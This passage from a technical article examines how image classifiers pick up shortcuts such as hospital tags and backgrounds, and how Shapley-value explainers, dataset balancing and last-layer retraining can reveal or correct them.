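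Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the pretraining methods than to the data. Text in an image helps CLIP match the image to its caption, and a person in the centre of a photograph is likely to appear in most of its crops. A larger dataset therefore wouldn't necessarily help.

Some shortcuts are not tied to a particular place in the image. The researchers tested a defect detector that compares each manufactured product with photographs of sound ones. Its heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects but also scattered some credit over the background. When the researchers also divided the credit by spatial frequency, they found that the scattered part came from very fine detail. After they switched to resizing software that smooths out such detail, the detector missed 26% of defective products, up from 4%. Shapley values for patches might show the scattered credit, but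 not the reason for it.

The problem also occurs outside images. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a 2026 review, describes language models that pick up on patterns in prompts and medical networks that respond to scanner properties.

### COVID-19 radiographs

Early in the pandemic, several published COVID-19 detectors took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues copied this design, using 408 positive radiographs from the GitHub collection and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that this "worst-case confounding" lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease. Such data contains no conflict cases, so testing on it can't show whether a network has learned to recognise the dataset or the disease.

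The networks did well on new images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. "Half" probably refers to the part of the AUC above 0.5, because halving an AUC close to 1 would mean the networks were only guessing. Simpler networks had the same problem. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish radiograph as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

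They then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because both classes came from the same region. These networks also did badly on images from the other dataset.

Swapping the laterality markers between a COVID-negative and a COVID-positive image revealed part of the cause of the drop. Putting the positive image's marker on the negative image raised the log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only 4 of 1,000 random patch swaps raised them more. The reverse swap divided the positive image's odds by about 280, a larger fall than any random swap produced. The saliency maps had also highlighted the shoulders, which tend to appear higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700.

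DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. Networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray at outside hospitals almost as well as at their own, so a detector that relied on either might lose little accuracy. Accuracy can also fall for reasons other than shortcuts, because different equipment can make real signs of disease harder to recognise. The size of the drop at outside hospitals therefore doesn't prove their conclusion that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, although that conclusion is plausible.

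Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each test whether one image property, such as sharpness or contrast, can separate positive from negative cases. Both properties could separate the cases in COVIDx, an early open collection, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method can show that a shortcut is available, but not that a particular network uses it. It also finds only shortcuts based on properties that someone thought to test.

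### Comparing rankings across three models

A marker can be cut out and moved, but the signs of a patient's sex in a chest radiograph can't. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, designed a method called OSCAR for features like this, which people may not be able to see. It requires a label for the sensitive attribute, such as sex, but nobody has to mark where the attribute appears. It works as follows:

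1. Take the test model, which is the network under audit, and train two more. The baseline model learns the same task from data in which the attribute is balanced across the labels. The attribute model learns to predict the attribute from that balanced data.
2. Compute an attribution map for every test image and each of the three models. The main experiments used Grad-CAM.
3. Divide the maps into the same regions, average the attribution in each region, and rank the regions from most to least important.
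4. Take each region's median rank over all the test images, which gives one ranking per model.
5. Fit a straight line that predicts the test model's ranks from the baseline's, and keep the residuals, which are the parts the line doesn't explain. Do the same for the attribute model, then correlate the two sets of residuals.

The result is called a partial correlation. A high value means that the test model departs from the baseline towards the regions that reveal the attribute. OSCAR then maps how much each region contributes to the correlation.

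In the following invented example, the task is to recognise hair colour, the attribute is sex, and 1 is the most important region.

| Region | Baseline model | Sex model | Shortcut model | Nearly unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Eyes | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Jaw | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Background | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The shortcut model has a partial correlation of 0.80 with the sex model, and the jaw accounts for about three quarters of that correlation. The nearly unbiased model differs from the baseline only in the order of the last two regions, but its partial correlation is −0.95. The measure shows the direction in which a model departs from the baseline, but not how far.

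#### Results on faces, chests and brains

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on three tasks: recognising blond hair in CelebA photographs, fluid around the lungs in CheXpert radiographs, and Alzheimer's disease in ADNI brain scans. They biased each test model by linking the label to sex in its training data. In the CelebA training set, for example, 9,950 of the 10,000 images showed either blond women or non-blond men. For ResNet-50, the partial correlations were at least 0.96 on CelebA, 0.90 on CheXpert and 0.89 on ADNI.

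As the researchers added more images that broke the pattern, the correlations fell towards zero on CheXpert and became negative on CelebA. The researchers interpret the negative values as a sign that the models had shifted away from the regions that reveal sex. The four-region example suggests that the rankings may instead have become so similar that small differences determined the correlation.

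The significance test shuffles the regions and checks how often chance produces an equally strong correlation. This probably makes the results look more certain than they are, because shuffling regions separately ignores the similarity between neighbouring regions' values. These values are similar because, for images of this size, ResNet-50's final layer has only 49 positions, which Grad-CAM enlarges to cover the whole image.

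In a further experiment that doesn't depend on this test, the researchers used OSCAR's maps to reduce the influence of shortcut regions inside the finished network and increase that of task regions. They then measured accuracy on the worst-performing of the four combinations of label and sex. For ResNet-50 on CelebA, this accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, while shuffled maps gave an average of 21.1%, so the regions OSCAR found evidently affected the network's predictions. On CheXpert, it rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and for another architecture it fell slightly. The evidence that OSCAR locates the right regions is therefore much weaker for chest radiographs than for faces.

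Achara and colleagues also measured how clearly the networks encoded sex by training a simple classifier to predict it from ResNet-50's internal features. The classifier's AUC was 0.982 for the biased network and 0.972 for the balanced one on CelebA, and 0.924 and 0.909 on CheXpert. The balanced networks encoded sex almost as clearly as the biased ones, even though they were much more accurate on the worst-off group. A side network attached to a balanced network could therefore use sex as a cue even if the balanced network hardly uses it.

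OSCAR works with any attribution method, so it could use Shapley values from side networks. But if the test model's side network is trained on biased images and the baseline model's on balanced ones, an error that the test model's side network learns from the biased images could be mistaken for a shortcut in the test model. Training all the side networks on the same balanced images would reduce this risk.

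### Accuracy for different groups of people

An explanation method can also work better for some people than for others. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a diagnostic model that relies on the hospital's name. If the explanations reveal this for men but point to fever and heart rate for women, doctors will overrule the model's bad diagnoses for men and follow them for women.

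Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how the faithfulness of explanations differed between groups on four tabular datasets. One method they tested was LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input. The results below show how often LIME's linear model gave the same answer as the original model, a neural network. On census data used to predict income, this agreement differed by 20.6 percentage points between men and women. On data about law students, agreement for one racial group was 21.4 points below average. The corresponding shortfalls were under 1 point for intensive-care patients and criminal defendants.

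The disadvantaged group isn't always the minority. In the census data, the worse-explained sex made up about two thirds of the people. This share can be inferred from the agreement scores, which were 6.9 points below the average for that sex. With two groups, dividing this shortfall by the gap in agreement between the groups gives the other group's share of the data, which here is about a third.

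SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature. This follows from the efficiency axiom, which fixes only the sum of the attributions, so it is weak evidence that the right features got the credit. A learned explainer with the efficiency correction would also have no gaps if the correction used the model's own outputs. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues kept only some of the features, as people often do to make explanations easier to read.

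Dai and colleagues used a different test and got a different result. They added random noise to every feature outside the explanation's top few and measured how far the prediction moved. If the explanation had found the important features, the prediction should barely change. Across their measures of explanation quality, SHAP was one of the methods most likely to show differences between groups, especially when the model was complex. This test comes closer to measuring whether the right features got the credit. However, if the model's output is more sensitive to noise for women, the test would show a gap even when the explanations were equally good for both sexes.

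Explanations that are more accurate for one group than another can also make a model look more or less biased than it is. Suppose a model gives men and women the same average risk, but the explanations imply an average risk that is 0.05 too high for women and correct for men. Someone who audits the model through its explanations would find a bias of 0.05 that doesn't exist. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the error in the apparent bias equals the difference between the groups' average errors.

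A learned explainer uses the same weights for everyone, and the accuracy guarantee allows it to have much larger errors in a small group even when its average error is low. Training that emphasizes difficult cases may help. Balagopalan and colleagues first fitted LIME's linear model as usual, then refitted it with extra weight on the points it had got wrong. When the model being explained was a neural network, this reduced the gaps between groups on three of the four datasets but didn't eliminate them.

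### When nobody knows the right answer

In experiments with planted shortcuts, researchers know which network relies on them, but an engineer using a pretrained backbone doesn't. If her side network highlights a tag, she can't tell from the maps alone whether the backbone relies on the tag or the side network made an error.

She could still reach the wrong conclusion even if she also tests accuracy at another hospital. The backbone might rely on the film's border while the side network wrongly highlights the tag. Accuracy would then drop as she expected, but removing the tags wouldn't fix it.

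If hiding the tag changes the backbone's output much more than hiding other patches of the same size, the backbone relies on the tag. If the output stays the same, the backbone may still be able to use the tag, because the border may also reveal the hospital and make the tag unnecessary. Distinguishing these cases requires removing the tag and the border separately, then together.

The signs of sex in a chest radiograph may be spread across the whole image, and no simple edit can remove a feature like that. Researchers can instead compare networks trained on different data, as OSCAR does, but that comparison still depends on the accuracy of the attribution maps.

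## Can an explainer be trained to ignore a spurious feature?

An engineer who repeatedly sees the hospital tag highlighted in explanations may want to train the explainer to ignore it. This could mean that the explainer stops using the tag as its own cue, so it no longer produces a typical "tagged knee" map whenever it detects the tag. Its explanations would then describe the backbone more accurately. But it could also mean that the explainer stops showing that the backbone relies on the tag, which would make the explanations false.

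### Forcing the credit to zero

The shortcut model in the bird example outputs the background B and ignores the bird O. For a waterbird on water, the interventional values are 0.50 for B and 0 for O. If a training constraint forces B's value to 0, the efficiency axiom gives O the whole 0.50, although the model never uses O.

| Model and photo | Correct value of O | Correct value of B | O with B forced to 0 |
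|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model, waterbird on water | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shortcut model, waterbird on land | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Clean model, waterbird on water | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Clean model, waterbird on land | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

On the ordinary photo, the two models now have the same explanation. In the conflict case, the shortcut model's explanation attributes the error to the bird, so an engineer would conclude that the model mistakes the bird's plumage for a landbird's. She might collect more waterbird photos, which wouldn't help if they all showed water.

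The usual training loss penalises the forced values, which have a loss of 0.25, compared with 0 for the correct values. According to the forced values, showing the bird alone raises the output by 0.50 and showing the background alone changes nothing, but the reverse is true. The forced values also break the rule that an unused feature gets zero, which Ferrara lists among the properties of Shapley values. People can optimise explanations to hide a model's bias, so anyone who relies on a learned explainer should know what objective it was trained on.

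The legitimate options let the explainer give the tag as much credit as the backbone's behavior warrants. They either change the explainer's data, inputs or target values, or correct the backbone and then explain the corrected model.

### Balanced data for the explainer

The engineer could train the explainer on images where the tag is equally common on arthritic and healthy knees. In the bird example, suppose an explainer for the clean model looks only at the background and learns from interventional scores. Its lowest possible excess loss (the part that better explanations could remove) is 0.012 when bird and background agree in 95% of photos. This rises to 0.063 when they agree in half of the photos, because the background then carries no information about the bird. Using the bird could therefore reduce the loss about five times as much when training on the balanced photos.

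Balancing the data doesn't hide a shortcut. The backbone doesn't change and the targets still come from its scores, so the explanations still describe the original model. For the shortcut model, the background keeps its value of 0.50 or −0.50, and the explainer trains on more of the conflict cases where the shortcut is easiest to recognise. *Gnothi Seauton* used ordinary training data in its experiments, so the case for balancing AutoGnothi's data is an inference from calculations like this one and from results with classifiers.

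Balancing the surrogate's training images would also change the target values. On an ordinary photo, the observational credit for the feature the model ignores would fall from 0.225 to 0. If the engineer balances only the explainer's images, the target for that feature stays at 0.225, and the explainer may learn to reproduce it very accurately.

#### Finding enough conflict cases

Balanced data can be hard to assemble. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) used the Waterbirds benchmark, where the rarest combination of bird and background has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. Repeating those 56 images until the groups are equal in size could let the explainer memorise their explanations, so new images in which bird and background conflict would be more useful.

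The engineer can make new cases by pasting a tag onto some knee images and covering the tag on others. The backbone has to compute a new set of scores for each edited image, but nobody has to diagnose it again, because the explainer's targets don't depend on the correct diagnosis. She should choose the class to explain at random or use the backbone's prediction, so that training covers explanations of wrong predictions.

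If nobody has recorded which images carry the tag, she could look for conflict cases indirectly. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes automatic feature reweighting, which retrains part of a classifier with extra weight on images where it gives the correct class a low probability. Apart from an adjustment for class size, each image's weight is proportional to exp(−γp), where p is that probability and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9.

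This would find many of the conflict cases for a shortcut backbone, because that backbone gets them wrong, but it would probably miss them for a clean backbone, which gets them right. This gap is serious because an explainer that uses the tag as its own cue can make a clean backbone look biased.

#### Why worst-group training could misfire

A common alternative to balancing for classifiers is to concentrate training on the group with the highest loss. This could go wrong with a Shapley explainer because even exact Shapley values have a high loss on some groups. The earlier network outputs 0.90 if the image has a tag, an arthritic joint or both. For a tagged arthritic knee, exact Shapley values give each feature 0.40, but either feature alone raises the output by 0.80, so the loss is 0.16. For a tagged healthy knee, the tag gets the whole 0.80 and the loss is 0.

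An explainer that gives both kinds of knee the same compromise values, 0.42 for the tag and 0.38 for the joint, has a loss of 0.16 on the arthritic knees and 0.14 on the healthy ones. Worst-group training would therefore focus on the arthritic knees, whose values are nearly right, instead of the healthy ones, whose values are badly wrong. To avoid this, the engineer could compute reference values for a sample from each group and use them to compare the explainer's errors directly.

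### A separate encoder

Balanced data can't make up for information missing from the explainer's input. If a side network reads only late activations, and these are identical for the two kinds of tagged knee, it must give both the same values. The best values on balanced data are then 0.60 for the tag and 0.20 for the joint, each of which is off by 0.20 for both kinds of knee.

An explainer with its own encoder, such as ViT Shapley's, takes the image directly as input and can detect whether the joint is arthritic. The backbone stays frozen, so the explanations still describe the original model. But the explainer for ViT-base needs more than 40 times as many trainable weights as AutoGnothi's.

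The tests of ViT Shapley and AutoGnothi on ordinary images don't show which kind of explainer does better on conflict cases. A separate encoder can also detect the tag, possibly even when the backbone barely encodes it, so an explainer with its own encoder would still need balanced data. A design that uses less compute, which is only an inference from the knee example, would give the side network a small encoder for the raw image as well as the backbone's activations.

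### A different value function

Interventional scores prevent the bird from getting credit in the shortcut model merely because it is correlated with the background. Jethani and colleagues and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues have trained explainers on such scores, though only for tabular data. But the scores don't control which cues the explainer uses. The explainer in the balancing example was trained on interventional scores and still relied only on the background. Interventional scores and balanced data solve different problems, so the engineer may need both.

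For images, interventional scores usually require collages that look nothing like a radiograph. If the engineer suspects a particular tag, she can mostly avoid this by dividing the image into only two features, the corner with the tag and everything else. She hides the corner by replacing it with the corner of another radiograph, and hides everything else by pasting the tagged corner onto another patient's radiograph. Both edits give fairly believable images.

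With 100 other radiographs, this takes 200 new runs of the backbone for each image she explains, plus one run on the image itself. It also takes 100 runs on the unedited radiographs, but she can reuse those results for every image. This gives a Shapley value for the corner as a whole, which may not equal the sum of its patches' separate values. She could use this value to check a learned explainer on suspicious images, or train the explainer to predict it.

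#### Causal Shapley values

Causal Shapley values account for which features influence which others. FastSHAP's loss works with any set of coalition scores, so a learned explainer could in principle be trained on causal ones, though this too is an inference. Training on causal scores would probably add little for the hospital tag, because the causal values there equal the interventional ones.

Skin cancer is a case where they differ. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) mentions a melanoma classifier that was sensitive to surgical markers, which often appear on suspicious lesions. A doctor plausibly adds the marker because of how the lesion looks. If a classifier used only the marker, the lesion would still get causal credit, as the bird did in the shortcut model, but all of it would be indirect.

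The engineer would see this only if the learned explainer output direct and indirect effects separately. The least core would be an even less convenient target because it often allows several solutions.

### Retraining the last layer

If the backbone relies on the tag, it is better to correct the backbone. Kirichenko and colleagues propose deep feature reweighting, which freezes a trained network's earlier layers and replaces the last one with a logistic regression. The regression is fitted to a small dataset in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common. A penalty on its weights tends to remove unnecessary features.

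The experiments tested the method on classifying bird photos, celebrities' hair colour (with gender as the spurious feature), logical relations between sentences, and the toxicity of online comments. The table shows percent accuracy for the worst-performing group and the average across all groups, weighted by each group's share of the training data.

| Benchmark | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
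|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The average falls because the spurious feature usually helps on data that resembles the training set.

The method works when the frozen layers have learned the genuine feature as well as the spurious one. In another experiment, every waterbird in the training data was on water and every landbird was on land. The resulting network classified only 38.4% of its worst group correctly when the test backgrounds varied. On plain grey backgrounds the figure was 94%, so the network had learned to recognise the birds but gave the backgrounds too much weight. But retraining was not always enough in a test on composite images, which had an easily recognised digit in the top half and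 a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, retraining couldn't fully recover the vehicle feature.

#### What remains after retraining

Le and colleagues applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had coloured patches on the skin beside them, while none of the malignant ones did. To create the missing group, the researchers digitally added patches to some malignant images in the validation and test sets.

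| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch added | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The improvement on malignant lesions doesn't show that retraining removed a shortcut. Before retraining, the added patches barely changed accuracy on malignant lesions, so they evidently weren't causing the mistakes. A more likely cause is that the training set had more than seven benign images for each malignant one. Retraining on balanced data made the network predict cancer more often, which raised accuracy on malignant lesions and lowered it on benign ones.

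After retraining, the network did much better on malignant lesions with a patch than on those without. It may have learned to recognise the editing, because every malignant image with a patch was edited. An explainer trained on pasted tags could learn the same kind of cue. The engineer should therefore paste tags onto both healthy and arthritic knees, and replace some real tags with pasted ones.

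The researchers' activation maps also suggest that some reliance on the patches remained. The new layer gave zero weight to 96% of the network's features. Some of the remaining features responded to the lesion when it appeared alone, but to the patch when one was present. Changing the last layer's weights can't separate the two signals within such a feature. This may also be why Salman and colleagues couldn't fully remove the yellow square's influence with the earlier layers frozen. Le and colleagues caution that the activation maps may be inaccurate.

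#### Where the benefit comes from

Hill and colleagues found that retraining the last layer sharply raised accuracy on the worst group when the retraining data had better group balance than the original training data, but brought no improvement when the balance was the same. Retraining sometimes seems to help even when the new data has the same imbalance as the old. They first suspected that this was because the network's features behave differently on images it hasn't seen, but their experiments didn't support the idea. Some methods that appear to work without group labels turned out to balance the groups indirectly. The engineer therefore needs conflict cases to correct the network as well as to train its explainer.

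Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, propose a method that doesn't need group labels. A network's features vary much more between images along some directions than others. A linear classifier with an ordinary penalty on large weights favours the high-variance directions, because it can use them with small weights. Whitening transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which removes this preference.

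They tested whitening on simulated data with one genuine feature, one spurious feature that agreed with the label in 90% of 1,000 training examples, and many noise features. The spurious feature had five times the scale of the genuine one. Whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy on balanced test data when there were fewer noise features than examples, and it still clearly helped when there were more. Putting their settings into their theorem for that harder case gives the genuine feature about 46 times as much influence on the score as the spurious one.

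Whitening could also be applied to the activations that enter AutoGnothi's side network, though this is an inference, and the theorem covers only linear classifiers. It should help most if the tag produces large, consistent differences in the activations. If these differences are small, whitening would amplify them.

#### Explaining the corrected model

A network with a new last layer is a new model, so explanations of the old one no longer apply. AutoGnothi's side network would receive the same activations, because the earlier layers haven't changed, but its target values would be different. The surrogate and the explainer therefore have to be trained again. The old explainer's weights might be a good starting point, provided someone checks the new explanations against reference values.

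Most of this retraining may be avoidable. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) builds networks that use linearity. A last layer computes a weighted sum of the network's final features, so an explainer could learn Shapley values for each of these features once, and the engineer could combine them with the weights of any last layer.

For example, suppose one feature detects the arthritic joint and the other detects the tag, and each has a Shapley value of 1 for its own patch and 0 elsewhere. If the old layer computes 2 × joint + 3 × tag, the values are 2 for the joint and 3 for the tag. If the new layer reduces the tag's weight to 0.1, the values become 2 and 0.1, and the explainer needs no further training. For ViT-base, the explainer would need 768 outputs per patch, and small errors in them could add up. The design also works only for the layer's raw scores, whereas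 AutoGnothi explains probabilities. It is inferred from the linearity axiom.

### Penalising attributions during training

Developers can penalise certain explanations during training instead of correcting a finished network. The training loss is then the usual prediction loss plus a penalty on the attributions, weighted by λ. Wang and colleagues cite Ross and colleagues (2017) and Rieger and colleagues (2020) as examples of this approach. They stress that such a penalty changes the model itself. If it succeeds, the tag receives little attribution because the model makes little use of it.

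One alternative to a learned explainer is a network built from small modules with two to four inputs each, few enough to calculate Shapley values directly. A shallow version gives the network's exact Shapley values, and a deep version gives approximate ones. On a breast cancer dataset, a penalty that favours sparse explanations raised the deep network's sparsity score from 0.21 to 0.84, while its accuracy stayed at 96.0%. So a penalty can change the explanations considerably without reducing accuracy. But this penalty didn't target a known shortcut, and the explanations came from the network's structure, not from a learned explainer.

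A general preference for sparse explanations could even favour a shortcut. Saadallah's *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* penalises the entropy of attributions, which is low when a few features get most of the credit. The entropy is 0 for a model that gets all its evidence from a tag in one patch, and about 3.0 for one that uses the joint and spreads the credit evenly over 20 patches. If the tag reliably predicts the label, the penalty would push the model towards the tag.

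Penalising the spurious feature directly avoids this, but the effect depends on the value function. Suppose the bird model gradually shifts its reliance from the background to the bird. On an ordinary photo, a penalty on the square of B's interventional value falls from 0.25 to 0 as the model becomes clean. With the observational value, the penalty falls only from 0.076 to 0.051. An observational penalty would barely distinguish the biased model from the clean one, and would still penalise the clean one.

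Penalising the tag's patch may also shift the model's reliance to other patches that reveal the hospital. In Zech and colleagues' NIH images, most regions could reveal it. If the penalty uses estimates from a learned explainer, it can be low because an estimate is wrong, even though the model still relies on the tag. The engineer should therefore run the finished model with and without the tag, then compute new reference values.

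### Training prediction and explanation together

Fan, Yang and Ma (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization*, train one network to predict and explain. Its encoder gives each patch a value for every class, and the network's score for a class is the sum of the patches' values. The explanation therefore satisfies efficiency automatically. Training minimises:

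L = L_class + λ · E [ ( Σ Φ(xₛ) − sᵀΦ(x) )² ]

L_class is the ordinary classification loss. Φ(x) contains the patch values for the complete image, and sᵀΦ(x) adds up those that belong to coalition s. Σ Φ(xₛ) is the network's score when given only that coalition. The second term is FastSHAP's loss with the network itself in place of the surrogate. Fan and colleagues consider this an advantage because FastSHAP and ViT Shapley explain their surrogates.

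On ImageNet, their version of ViT-base was 76.8% accurate, compared with 75.0% for the ordinary version, although some of the gain may come from the additional fine-tuning. Duo, the jointly trained network in *Gnothi Seauton*, lost accuracy. The results may differ because Duo used separate heads for prediction and explanation, whereas here the prediction is the sum of the explanation.

The explanations also did better on standard measures. Removing the pixels ranked most important lowered confidence by 0.803 on average, compared with 0.676 for ViT Shapley. However, ViT Shapley was explaining the ordinary network, so the two figures come from different models. A network's confidence may fall faster because of how it was trained, regardless of how good the explanations are. The maps also matched the outlines of objects more closely, but that tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

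This directly tests a learned Shapley explainer, but on ordinary data without a planted shortcut. The training objective doesn't discourage shortcuts, because the classification loss rewards any feature that predicts the label. Fine-tuning also changes the backbone, so the explanations describe the fine-tuned network rather than the original. The method is better suited to developing a model than to auditing a finished one.

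Additive models connect prediction and explanation even more tightly, because they sum a separate function of each feature, and each function's output, measured from its baseline, is that feature's Shapley value. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) trains additive models that produce their Shapley values in one forward pass. A developer could delete the tag's function, which would remove both the tag's direct effect on the prediction and its Shapley value. But a purely additive model can't use interactions between patches, and recognising a diseased joint probably requires them.

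A developer could instead add a penalty on the tag to Fan and colleagues' objective, though this is again only an inference. In a transformer, self-attention can pass information about the tag to the joint's patch. The network could then give the tag's patch a value of zero and add the tag's effect to the joint's value, so the prediction would still depend on the tag. This would increase the error measured by the Shapley term, because the joint's value would change whenever a coalition hid the tag. But if λ is too small, training may remove only the tag's credit and leave the shortcut in place.
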